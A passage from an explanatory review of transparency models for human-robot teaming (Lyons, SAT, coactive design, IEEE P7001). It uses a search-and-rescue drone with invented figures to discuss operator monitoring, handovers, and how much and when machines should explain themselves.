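This trade is worth making only if the detector is good enough. Suppose a supervisor watching plain video finds 60 of every 100 people. With boxes, the supervisor confirms everyone the drone has marked but finds only 10% of the people it has missed. If the drone marks 80 people, the supervisor finds those 80 and 2 of the other 20, for a total of 82. If it marks only 40, the supervisor finds those 40 and 6 of the other 60, for a total of 46, which is fewer than the 60 found with plain video.

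In general, if the drone detects a share d of the people, the supervisor finds a share b on plain video, and a share u of unmarked people when boxes are on, then boxes help only if

d + (1 − d)u > b.

With these invented figures, the drone has to detect more than about 56% of people before the boxes are worthwhile. The calculation ignores false boxes, which would waste the supervisor's time and raise that threshold.

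The worry about attention is reasonable, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), a study of drivers on real roads, notes that people look longer at augmented-reality graphics and may not fully take in the road. It also cites two studies in which boxes around hazards, such as pedestrians or a braking car, made drivers less likely to overlook hazards. Those results support putting boxes around dangers the car has detected, but they don't show whether drivers would notice a pedestrian without a box.

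*Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) used a driving simulator to test how highlighting objects affects drivers' awareness of those objects and of others in the scene. In light traffic, 55.3% of people who had been unaware of an object became aware of it when the car highlighted it, compared with 36.8% when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Highlighting also had no significant effect on awareness of other objects. This is mildly reassuring, but an experiment that could not confirm a benefit for the highlighted objects might also have missed a drop in awareness of the others.

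People may also learn to ignore a poor detector. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, found that accurate visual cues helped people respond faster to hazards. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, unreliable warning sounds had no significant effect on people's ability to detect hazards. If operators treat unreliable boxes the same way, the boxes will do little harm but won't help. But boxes may be harder to ignore than sounds because they occupy part of the view that the operator has to search.

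Even accurate graphics give people more to look at. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* warns that the graphics and a complex road scene together may exceed what a driver can process at once.

Researchers could test the danger by leaving some people unmarked in drone video, then comparing how many of those people operators find with the boxes on and off. They should repeat the test at several detection rates, since boxes that help when the drone finds 80% of people may do harm when it finds 40%.

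## What the machine knows about the operator and the division of work

Suppose the supervisor of the search-and-rescue drone has been steering it by hand near a cliff and lets go of the controls, expecting it to resume flying by itself. The drone is still in manual mode and drifts into the rock. The crash happened because nothing showed whose job it was to steer, even though the display may have correctly shown the drone's purpose, its task, how it chose routes and where the cliff was.

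Lyons thought the four kinds of information about the machine were not enough because they leave out the people working with it. He argued that a machine also needs information about who is responsible for which tasks, what the operator is trying to achieve and how the operator is coping, and that it should show people what it has registered. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang, Lyons and colleagues, argues more broadly that people and machines work better as a team when each has good information about the other's capabilities and limits.

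### Who is responsible for what

The teamwork model covers the division of work and the machine's current level of autonomy. Lyons suggested describing the division with the same four functions that the French team later used for its car display. The table applies these functions to the drone, with an invented division of work.

| Function | Ordinary search | Flight near the cliff |
|---|---|---|
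| Information acquisition | Drone films the ground | Drone films the cliff |
| Information analysis | Drone marks possible victims | Supervisor judges the distance to the rock |
| Decision-making | Drone proposes a route, supervisor approves it | Supervisor chooses the route |
| Action execution | Drone flies the route | Supervisor steers |

A label such as "partly autonomous" would not have prevented the crash, because it would fit both columns, but the message "You are steering" would have had a better chance of preventing it.

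Lyons expected this information to make the machine more predictable, which he considered an important source of trust. He also wanted operators to be able to change the level of autonomy when time is short. He wanted people and machines to have agreed norms for uncertain moments, especially when one person supervises several robots. One such norm might be that a drone hovers if the supervisor releases the controls without choosing a new mode.

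### What the machine infers about the person

The human state model covers the operator's mental, emotional and physical condition. Lyons suggested that the robot respond differently to each kind of problem. If the operator seems overloaded, the robot might recommend that it take on more of the work for a while. If the operator seems frustrated, angry or afraid, it might ask whether they need help or more information. If the operator seems tired, it might raise an alert, or even take control if the fatigue threatens safety.

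A machine that monitors its operator is transparent in Lyons's sense only if it also discloses what it has detected. A car that tracks the driver's eyelids and brakes earlier when they droop has a model of the driver, but if it doesn't disclose this, the driver may think the brakes are faulty.

The safety case for monitoring the operator is easiest to see in driving. *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds* (Walford, 2026) reports a US National Sleep Foundation estimate that 145 million American adults have driven while impaired by sleepiness, nearly 35 million of them at least once a month. A driver who is falling asleep has trouble noticing it, but a camera can watch the driver continuously.

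Lyons took his examples from a 2008 paper by the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, who described systems that redirect a driver's attention, systems that warn, and systems that act when the driver fails to. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, reports that every new car sold in Europe must now have a system that detects distraction and warns the driver. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, contrasts this with American policy, which is moving towards cars with no driver to monitor.

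The European rule shows that regulators accept the safety case, but it doesn't show how many crashes the cameras prevent. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) reports that systems in other settings that adapt to a person's mental state in real time have measurably improved performance and safety, but that adaptive cars first need a reliable way to estimate that state.

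### A handover in five steps

Suppose the supervisor now has four drones in the air at night and is steering one of them by hand. The control software monitors the supervisor's workload and can take over the steering. The handover has five steps, and each can go wrong.

The first is measurement. A camera below the screen records the width of the supervisor's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. They also widen in dim light, such as when the supervisor turns from a bright map to night video. In a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) took separate resting measurements for displays of different brightness to account for this. That is harder when the brightness of the video keeps changing.

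The software then has to infer the operator's state from the measurement. Even if the wide pupils reflect effort, the supervisor may still be coping well. Engineers also need examples in which they know the operator's true state, and these are hard to collect. Smith (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, notes that many tests of situation awareness require researchers to pause the task and ask questions, which is impossible during a real rescue. People's bodies also differ, so a threshold that suits one supervisor may be wrong for another. One response is to fit the model to each person, as *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) does.

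The third step is to tell the supervisor what the machine has inferred and what change it proposes. If the message reads "Your pupils have been wide for two minutes. Shall drone 3 steer itself?", the supervisor can realise that the dark video widened them. A message that reads only "Overload detected" leaves out the evidence the supervisor needs to check the inference. But the longer message takes more time to read, and it arrives when the supervisor may already have too much to do.

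During the transfer of control, the supervisor and the drone may both try to steer, or neither may. The drone may also lack information the supervisor had. If the supervisor was steering around a power line that is missing from the drone's map, an automatic takeover meant to prevent an accident could fly the drone into the line.

The last step is returning the task, and here a badly chosen threshold can make control bounce back and forth. Suppose the software takes over when estimated workload exceeds 70 on an invented scale of 100. The supervisor is at 80, and steering accounts for 25 of that. After the transfer, workload falls to 55. If the software returns the task as soon as workload is below 70, the supervisor is immediately back at 80. The software should wait until workload is below

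70 − 25 = 45,

so that the supervisor can take the steering back without crossing the limit again. The supervisor also needs to know what has changed in the meantime, such as the drone's position and heading, before steering again.

### When pilots could refuse the handover

Vogl and colleagues tested the announcement and the transfer with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software could take over any of the tasks, but the researchers set its performance to about 80% for three of them and 85% for the circle.

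Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. In the voluntary conditions, a coloured switch suggested handing a task over or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced conditions, the software moved tasks back and forth and the aviator could not intervene. The transparent displays had an extra panel with the aviator's estimated workload, the thresholds for a handover and some control over how the software made its decisions. The opaque displays had only the switches. The extra panel was therefore close to Lyons's human state model, but because it also added controls, the study did not test disclosure alone.

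The researchers concluded that the transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handovers for demanding flights. But their averages contradict much of what they say about the displays. In the first three rows of the table, higher figures are better.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
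|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Aviators multitasked more efficiently and anticipated events better with the transparent displays, and rated their workload about the same. Only their understanding was better with the opaque displays. The researchers reversed the sign of some scores for their analysis, including multitasking efficiency, and may have misread the direction of the results afterwards. Until they resolve the contradiction, the study is poor evidence that showing operators their estimated workload does harm.

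The evidence for voluntary handovers is more consistent. Understanding averaged 0.84 when aviators could decide and 0.64 when they could not. This score depended partly on whether aviators knew which tasks had been automated, and people who make a change themselves should find it easier to remember. However, aviators were somewhat worse at reporting the current state of the instruments when handovers were voluntary.

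While the software was doing the fuel task, aviators also spent less of their viewing time looking at that task when handovers were voluntary (about 13%) than when they were forced (26%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could equally be complacency, because the software was far from perfect and needed some checking. Questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

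The study did not test the first two steps of a handover. The researchers recorded heart activity and pupil width, but considered these signals too noisy to trigger handovers for now, so the software estimated workload from the combination of tasks in progress. The aviators therefore never had to deal with software that had misread their bodily signals.

### Showing people the machine's picture of them

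Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested whether people benefit from seeing what a robot has inferred about them. A simulated robot searched a building while each participant watched the surroundings, identified people and vehicles, and warned the robot about anyone approaching. The analysis covered 40 people with an average age of 21, most of whom had some college education.

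In every scenario, the robot displayed its own goal, its reasons and the outcome it expected. In half of them, it also displayed what it took to be the participant's goal, reasons and expected outcome. Separately, Lakhmani varied whether the robot occasionally asked participants to confirm their reasons.

By itself, the additional display had no significant effect on performance, situation awareness, workload, trust or attitudes to the robot. People already know their own goals, so they have little reason to read about them unless the robot might be wrong, and in this experiment it never was. The display might have mattered if the robot had sometimes misjudged a participant and acted on the mistake, which is what worries people about the human state model.

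Participants identified slightly fewer targets when the robot asked questions (26.5 of 28, compared with 26.9 when it did not), apparently because answering took time. But they found the robot that asked questions slightly more likeable and intelligent. Lakhmani suggests that spoken answers might avoid the lost time. A short question could be an easy way for software to check an inference with a busy supervisor before acting on it.

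*A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2023) compared two versions of "Gymmy", a robot trainer for older people that demonstrates arm exercises and counts the user's correct repetitions with a camera. The simpler version set the number of repetitions at random. The fuller version adjusted the number to the user's performance, explained each change and stopped halfway to ask whether the user wanted more or fewer.

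Twenty-one people aged 75 to 85 tried both versions, but the researchers excluded two for technical reasons and four who had not noticed a difference between the versions. The remaining 15 rated the fuller version as more useful, by 5.8 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and slightly easier to use. Their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly. Excluding the four who noticed no difference probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be for users in general.

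The experiment also can't show whether disclosure helped, because the fuller version gave people a better exercise plan and explained it. A robot that adjusted the exercises silently might have done just as well. Users completed 73% of the requested repetitions with the fuller version and 65% with the simpler one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, since a robot can raise this percentage by requesting fewer repetitions. Someone who manages six repetitions scores 60% if the robot requests ten and 75% if it requests eight.

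### Objections to monitoring the operator

Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) states the privacy objection in its title. The objection is stronger at work, where a record of a supervisor's fatigue could affect their pay or job. Unlike the rest of Lyons's scheme, which informs the operator about the machine, this kind of transparency can reveal the operator's condition to an employer. Showing the fatigue estimate only to the operator and deleting it after the shift would reduce this risk, but investigators might then lack evidence after an accident. Asking people how they are coping is less intrusive, but it depends on their noticing and admitting that they are tired.

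Wrong inferences are a more immediate danger, and how much they matter depends on what the machine does next. Let p be the chance that the operator really is overloaded, B the harm that acting prevents if so, and C the harm that acting causes if not. Acting is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose a supervisor is overloaded in 50 of 1,000 minutes. The monitor detects 40 of these but also raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 950 minutes, so about 30% of its alarms (40 of 135) are correct. If a chime prevents 9 units of harm when the supervisor is overloaded and causes 1 when they are not, it is worth sounding whenever the probability of overload is above 10%. If a takeover prevents 10 units of harm when the supervisor is overloaded but causes 15 when it interrupts one who is coping, that probability has to be above 60%. With these invented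 figures, an alarm justifies a chime but not a takeover.

A forced takeover also reverses the usual order of authority, in which the person judges the machine. Auto GCAS also overrides pilots, but it responds to the flight path, regardless of the pilot's condition. A takeover triggered by an assessment that the operator is unfit is harder for the operator to dispute, because the software may treat the reply "I'm fine" as a tired person's poor judgement.

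A handover system that always needs the operator's approval would be useless to someone who has fallen asleep. Vogl and colleagues recommend that operators normally approve each handover and that designers reserve forced handovers for emergencies, with a clear justification and a quick way to regain control.

The drone's software could avoid much of the guesswork by relying on what the supervisor does, like Inagaki's systems, which act when a driver fails to. It could display "Are you still steering?" and make the drone hover if the supervisor didn't answer within ten seconds. A supervisor who was busy with another drone would lose a little time and could resume steering with one button.

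## How the four kinds of information compare with other models

Lyons sorted information by subject: the machine's purpose, task, reasoning and surroundings, and the people it works with. Other researchers started from the reasons people trust machines, the steps by which a machine turns data into action, what an operator has to understand, or what teammates need from each other. Their schemes overlap heavily with his, but each leaves something out.

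### Purpose, process and performance

In 2004, Lee and See named three things that trust in automation depends on. Purpose is whether people use the machine as its designers intended. Process is whether its methods suit the job. Performance is how reliably it does the job now and has done it in the past.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the three with an unmanned vehicle that looks for threats along a route. The operator should know that this is the vehicle's current purpose, and whether its algorithm only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. As for performance, the operator should know that the vehicle is unreliable in some terrain but can accurately mark threats with a laser pointer.

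Lee and See used their three factors to explain trust, and in 2012 Lee proposed that designers show operators all three, along with their history, in a simple graphical form. The history can be as informative as the current value. For example, if a drone detects half of victims now but detected 90% in the same conditions last month, its sensor may be failing. Lyons wanted machines to report their reliability in context, but he did not list their track record separately.

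### From data to action

The four functions (acquisition, analysis, decision and action) behind the French car display and Lyons's teamwork model come from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who described them in 2000 as stages of information processing. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from complete human control to complete autonomy.

The stages are useful for tracing a mistake. If a drone reports that a gully is empty when someone is lying in it, the camera may not have captured the person (acquisition) or the software may not have recognised them (analysis). Flying lower might solve the first problem, while a person studying the video might solve the second. But the sequence starts when data arrive and ends with the action, so it doesn't cover why anyone built the machine or what the action will lead to.

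### The three levels of SAT

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, built the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, partly from Lee's three factors. They also used Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and anticipation, and a computer science framework called beliefs, desires and intentions. Bhaskara explains that in this framework a machine's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. Chen and colleagues also drew on Lyons and Havig, so SAT is partly based on Lyons's work as well as being an alternative to it.

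Suppose a search-and-rescue drone climbs because of gunfire. With invented details, the three levels could look like this:

- Level 1 gives the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions: "Climbing to 240 m."
- Level 2 gives its reasoning and the constraints it considered: "Gunfire below. Flight under 200 m is unsafe."
- Level 3 gives its predictions, their likelihood and their uncertainty: "60% chance of finishing the search before dark."

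The uncertainty at level 3 can change a decision. If the 60% comes from 120 successes in 200 similar flights, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If it comes from 3 successes in 5 flights, the interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A supervisor who has a backup plan with a well-established 50% chance of success should probably stay with the drone in the first case. In the second case, the record gives little reason to prefer either plan.

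Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before it. A supervisor who hasn't noticed that the drone is climbing can't understand why it is climbing. SAT's levels describe what is on the screen, and its designers did not think an operator always needs all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3) may be enough without level 2.

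Researchers have nevertheless tended to test SAT as if its levels had to be added in order. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that all 17 experiments in their review compared less information with progressively more. An experiment that always adds level 2 before level 3 can't show whether operators needed level 2.

Lyons's categories are also unranked, so a display of the machine's surroundings is no more transparent than a display of its task. He does suggest an order for learning them, because an operator who knows what a machine is for can make better sense of its actions.

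### SAT in both directions

In the original SAT model, information goes from the machine to the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model so that the machine and operator share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other and keep track of what each is contributing.

Suppose a machine reports that its plan satisfies three constraints. The operator has an intelligence report showing that one constraint no longer matters, and tells the machine to ignore that constraint. If the machine had shown only the plan, the operator might never have realised that a better plan was possible.

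The extended version is called Dynamic SAT because a change at one level affects the others. A vehicle that meets an obstacle on its way to a tree has to revise its predicted outcome, and the new prediction may lead it to choose another plan. The 2018 paper credits Lyons with the idea that a machine should convey which tasks belong to whom. Lakhmani tested something close to this two-way model with a robot that displayed its estimate of the participant's goal, reasons and expected outcome.

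The two schemes have therefore grown more alike. But dynamic SAT mostly covers the operator's role, goals and plans, while Lyons also wanted the machine to disclose signs of the operator's fatigue or distress.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence, meaning the ways in which people and robots rely on each other to do a job. They derive three requirements, which apply to the person as well as the robot:

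- Observability means making relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others.
- Predictability means acting in ways that others can rely on when they plan their own actions.
- Directability means being able to direct others and to take direction from them.

Directability is the most distinctive of these because it concerns control as well as information. Johnson and colleagues describe a field study of scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands and were unsure why it made some decisions. There were also some actions that only the robot could take, and the scientists had no authority over them. A good explanation might have cleared up their confusion, but it would not have let them change what the robot did.

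The method also helps designers work out what to disclose. For each step of a job, they list the abilities it requires, then rate how well each partner could do it alone or help the other. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can't always recognise a coffee mug. A person could make it more reliable, so the robot has to show what it is looking at and signal when it is unsure, and the person needs a way to answer.

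Some help is useful but not necessary, such as a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle this optional help. But they want designers to provide only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the designers have chosen, and they warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

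They present results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest with 26 teams from eight countries. A contest can show that a whole system works, but the competing systems differ in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of disclosure. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no controlled experiment based on coactive design.

### What each model leaves out

The table matches each scheme to Lyons's four models of the machine. The matches are approximate. "Gap" means a scheme has no clear place for that kind of information.

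| Lyons's model | Lee's factors | Processing stages | SAT | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Purpose | Gap | Mostly a gap (level 1 covers current goals) | Partly predictability, through rules agreed in advance |
| Task | Performance | Decision and action | Level 1, with limitations at level 3 | Observability of status |
| Analytical | Process | Analysis | Level 2 | Predictability, through knowing why the machine decides as it does |
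| Environment | Gap, except for effects on performance | Acquisition | No fixed place (level 1 or 2) | Observability of surroundings |
| *No separate place in the four* | History of performance | Who handles each stage (in Lyons's teamwork model) | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | Directability (partly in Lyons's teamwork model) |

The most serious gap in Lyons's scheme is the lack of prediction. A supervisor deciding whether to intervene has to compare what will happen if the machine continues with what will happen if it doesn't. Lyons's task model includes progress and capability, from which the supervisor might work out the likely result, but the supervisor may be watching several drones. Under SAT, the machine predicts the result instead.

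The chevrons in the F-16 illustrate this awkward gap. They show the pilot that an automatic recovery is getting closer, which is a level 3 prediction. In Lyons's scheme they fit best in the intentional model because they give notice of an override, although most of that model concerns things a pilot learns before take-off.

SAT has the opposite weakness. Bhaskara notes that "purpose" at level 1 means the machine's current goal, not why it was built or which rules it puts first. A SAT display for the F-16 could show a predicted collision and the planned recovery without showing that the system ranks avoiding harm above preventing a crash. Designers could list that ranking as a constraint at level 2 whenever it affects a decision, but the pilot may then learn of it too late.

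Adding "expected outcome and uncertainty" to Lyons's task model would fill the largest gap in his framework. A designer could also add to SAT a description of purpose and rules that operators study in training. Neither addition would require changes to the rest of the framework, so a designer can reasonably use both.

### One message in four categories

Overlaps are harder to repair than gaps. Suppose the drone displays this message: "Climbing to avoid a threat; detection reduced."

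"Climbing" is the drone's current action, so it belongs to the task model. "To avoid a threat" could belong to any of the other three because it describes something the drone has perceived (environment), gives the reason for the climb (analytical), and may reflect a rule that the drone protects itself before continuing a search (intentional).

"Detection reduced" is ambiguous because Lyons puts similar warnings in different categories. He puts the warning that mountains make the drone's sensors less reliable in the task model, under capability, but the warning that altitude makes them less effective in the environment model, under limitations. In both cases, the operator needs to know that outside conditions have made the sensors worse.

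This could cause problems in both design and experiments. If one team designs the task screen and another designs the environment screen, the warning could appear twice, or each team could leave it to the other. Two laboratories might both report that they had removed "environment information" from a display, when one had deleted "detection reduced" and the other had kept it. If their results differed, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the operators or from what each laboratory counted as environment information.

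Lyons uses "intent" in two senses, and using different words for the machine's purpose and its current goal would mostly remove the confusion. Capability is harder to assign to one kind of information, because a detection rate depends on both the sensor and the conditions. Lyons seems to have recognised this, since he wrote that combining the two would be a key part of what a robot tells people.

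SAT doesn't clearly classify the message either. "Detection reduced" could be a constraint on the drone's plan, which belongs at level 2, or a limitation on the result, which belongs at level 3. In Bhaskara's summary of the model, "history of past performance" appears at both levels.

Researchers have had to make similar choices when building SAT displays. The 2018 paper describes the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot mule that carries soldiers' supplies. Its level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to belong in level 2. The fullest of the four displays tested also showed uncertainty about the robot's perception of its surroundings, although in the model uncertainty is part of predicting the future.

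### How much, to whom and when

Even if the categories did not overlap at all, a designer could not use them to decide how much of each kind of information to show. Lyons warns that too much information, or an unintuitive display, may confuse and frustrate people, but he gives no way to tell when a display has reached that point. He says a system may need to inform people before, during or after an interaction, but he does not say which items should interrupt a busy operator or what to show people with different knowledge of the robot.

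Belsare and colleagues make a related complaint about the field, arguing that frameworks such as SAT clarify what transparency consists of but offer designers little tested guidance on how to present it while a person and a robot share control.

The newest models address this mainly by adding to SAT. *Designing Intent* (2025), a framework for industrial robots, combines the SAT level with choices about how abstractly to describe the task and whether to convey it by sight, sound or some other means. For example, a robot could describe the same moment as "reaching for a bolt" or "assembling the gearbox", and a person standing within reach of its arm probably needs the first description.

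*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) concentrates on when people need information. It recommends adapting the display to what the person already understands and to the phase of the task, with more forthcoming, higher-level messages during planning or when uncertainty is high. Uncertainty is high during the drone's climb, so this advice would favour predictions about the rest of the search. But an operator can also be busy at uncertain moments and have less time to read.

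*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) collects requirements that engineers can write into a specification. One is that a robotic system must report its state and its projected future state, including any failure or loss of performance. For example, it could report battery power compared with the distance to travel, along with the uncertainty of that projection. This is close to SAT's third level, but a buyer could check whether a delivered robot does it. Another is that both the crew and the support staff on the ground can obtain the robot's operating data, which at least makes two audiences explicit.

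The IEEE 7001 standard, from an international engineering association, divides transparency mainly by audience. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, the draft grades a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level above 0 specifies a property that an assessor can find present or absent.

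Each audience needs different information about the drone's climb. The supervisor needs the short message. A hiker underneath needs to know that the object overhead is an autonomous machine and is recording. An investigator may need a log of the sensor readings that the drone classified as gunfire, which would only distract the supervisor. The same drone could therefore score 4 for investigators and 1 for users, and averaging the two would hide the low score for users.

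The draft also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's actions. A reassuring phrase unrelated to the drone's decision would fail this requirement, even if the supervisor liked it. Level 1 generally requires what well-designed systems already provide, while some of the higher levels require methods that were still being researched in 2021.

Lyons's categories remain useful alongside such a standard. A grade for users indicates how far a system meets their needs in general, but a designer still has to decide whether the supervisor's screen should show the threat, the loss of detection or both.

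### A checklist or a theory

In *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) compared the guidance four models give on what to disclose, how and when. Van de Merwe and colleagues identify the four as Lyons's model, SAT, Dynamic SAT and coactive design. They report that the review examined five experiments and concluded that attempts to validate the models were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

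One reason was that researchers disagreed about which information belonged at which SAT level. Some experiments using the model in similar settings also produced inconsistent results for situation awareness, workload and performance. The ambiguous categories may have contributed to this, but so may differences in tasks and measurements.

Researchers have used SAT far more than Lyons's model. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used SAT, eight drew on a variety of sources and only Pokam Meguia's used Lyons's model. SAT's three levels provide ready-made conditions for an experiment, whereas anyone testing Lyons's model must first decide which category each message belongs in. SAT's wider use therefore doesn't show that it is the better guide to design.

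The best defence of Lyons is that he wrote a checklist to help designers decide what information a system should convey. It doesn't assume that operators mentally divide information into the same four kinds. Overlap between the kinds therefore does little harm. Considering "detection reduced" under both capability and environment wastes a few minutes of a designer's time, which is much better than missing it and building a drone that can mislead its supervisor.

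SAT is a stronger claim than Lyons's categories because it ties each level of information to a part of situation awareness. For example, level 2 information should help operators comprehend what the machine is doing, and level 3 information should help them anticipate what comes next. An experiment could show that the information doesn't help in these ways. Lyons's categories are harder to refute, but they are also less informative.

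The defence has limits. A checklist should be complete, and Lyons's has no separate entry for predicted outcomes. A checklist should also lead different designers to similar displays, and nobody appears to have tested whether this one does. A simple test would be to give several design teams the same drone and checklist, then count how many include the warning about detection.

Lyons's main claim is that disclosure improves reliance. This claim is about people's behaviour, so it could be false even if we treat the scheme as a checklist and every item on it is in the right place.

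## When and how to deliver the information

Even an accurate explanation can do harm if the operator is reading it while another drone flies towards a power line. The timing and form of disclosure, as well as its content, therefore affect whether it improves the operator's reliance on the robot.

### Training and the interface

Lyons saw two ways to give operators this information, through training and through the machine's interface. Training can mean lessons about the machine or practice with it, in staged exercises or on the job. The table shows how he would deliver each kind of information.

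| Lyons's model | Lessons about the machine | Practice with the machine | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Yes | | |
| Task | | Yes | Yes |
| Analytical | Yes | | Yes |
| Environment | | Yes | Yes |
| Teamwork | | Yes | Yes |
| Human state | | Yes | |

Operators can learn a machine's purpose and general method in training because these seldom change, but they need a display to see which goal a drone is pursuing at a given moment. The analytical model also appears under displays because a machine's reasons differ from one decision to the next.

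Practice also teaches operators how to interpret the display. A supervisor who has flown the drone in fog knows roughly how much to discount its reports when the screen shows "detection reduced". Lyons expected training about a machine's limits to be especially useful for calibrating trust. He cites a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, in which people developed better calibration strategies with unreliable automation than with highly reliable automation, which made them complacent.

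That is a reason to include failures in exercises, but doing so can lead supervisors to overestimate how often the drone fails. Suppose it fails in 5 of 20 exercise flights but only 1 of 20 real ones. Supervisors who take the exercises as typical will call it back too often, so instructors should also tell them the real failure rate.

Misunderstandings can start before training. Holder and colleagues include marketing and sales among the stages at which people gain or lose an understanding of a machine. If a sales brochure calls a drone "fully autonomous", an instructor may have to spend the first lesson correcting that impression.

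### Explaining before, during and after a mission

A NATO meeting paper, MP-HFM-300-23, argues against relying on explanations during a mission and proposes moving much of the explanation to planning, training and debriefing. Operators most want an explanation when something unusual is happening, which is also when they have the least attention to spare. Barber and Reinerman-Jones, who work on defences against small drones, likewise note that most research has provided transparency only during execution.

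The argument is persuasive because people delegate work to machines partly to save attention. Delegating doesn't save the supervisor any attention if following a drone's reasoning takes as much as flying the drone.

Another advantage of planning is that the operator can still change the plan. Suppose the software proposes that in strong wind the drone will fly home through a valley instead of over a ridge. The supervisor asks why, learns that the ridge is more exposed, and points out that a cable crosses the valley. The same exchange during the flight might come too late.

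An explanation given after a mission can't change the outcome, but a supervisor has time to check it. The supervisor can compare the drone's log with what rescuers found and look for patterns across several flights, such as a repeated excuse. This may protect against the unearned trust that explanations produced in the Fort Sill experiments.

The NATO proposal is limited because nobody can explain an unexpected event in advance. Suppose two drones interfere with each other's radios in a way their designers never foresaw, and one starts circling. No lesson or plan covers this, and the debriefing is hours away. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* that operators who can't understand what an automated system is doing in an unexpected event face a sudden rise in workload, which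 harms their decisions. Withholding an explanation at that moment therefore also takes up the operator's attention.

Preparation can still shorten explanations during flight. If a supervisor has already agreed on the wind plan, the message "Wind plan, drone 2" is enough; otherwise, the supervisor needs the rule, the reason and the new route. Designers can move predictable explanations to before the mission, leaving the operator time during it for the unpredictable ones.

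### How much an operator has time to read

An attention budget, here with invented figures, shows how quickly messages add up. Suppose a supervisor has four drones, each of which sends a message every 30 seconds, and each message takes 6 seconds to read. The share of the supervisor's time spent reading is

number of drones × reading time ÷ interval between messages = 4 × 6 ÷ 30 = 80%.

That leaves 12 seconds in each minute for looking at video, making decisions and giving orders, or 3 seconds per drone. A fifth drone would take up all the supervisor's time, and with a sixth, unread messages would pile up until the mission ended. Timing matters even with four drones, because if all the messages arrive together, the supervisor starts reading the last one 18 seconds late, and it could be the one about the power line.

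Shorter messages help a great deal. If training lets the supervisor understand a two-second code instead of a six-second sentence, reading takes 27% of the time.

A more drastic change is to send messages only about exceptions. Suppose each drone sends one such message every 10 minutes, and each message takes 15 seconds to read because it has to explain more. Reading the messages from all four drones then takes one minute in every 10, or 10% of the supervisor's time.

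This average doesn't reflect the busiest moments. A sudden storm could affect all four drones at once. Their messages would take a minute to read, and the operator wouldn't reach the last one for 45 seconds. The software should combine them into one message, such as "All drones returning: wind". It should also put the most urgent problem first, even if a less urgent message arrived earlier.

False alarms can use up much of the time saved. If each real exception comes with three false ones, the supervisor reads 16 messages instead of four in 10 minutes, and reading takes 40% of that time. Designers could make the drones less sensitive, but the drones would then miss more real problems.

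Silence is also ambiguous, because a drone that sends nothing may be working normally, may have lost its radio link, or may have a fault it hasn't detected. A small light that blinks each time a drone makes contact would rule out a lost link and take almost no time to read. It would not reveal an undetected fault, so reporting by exception still depends on how well the machine recognises exceptions, and the household tests of AI models showed how often a machine can miss its own setbacks.

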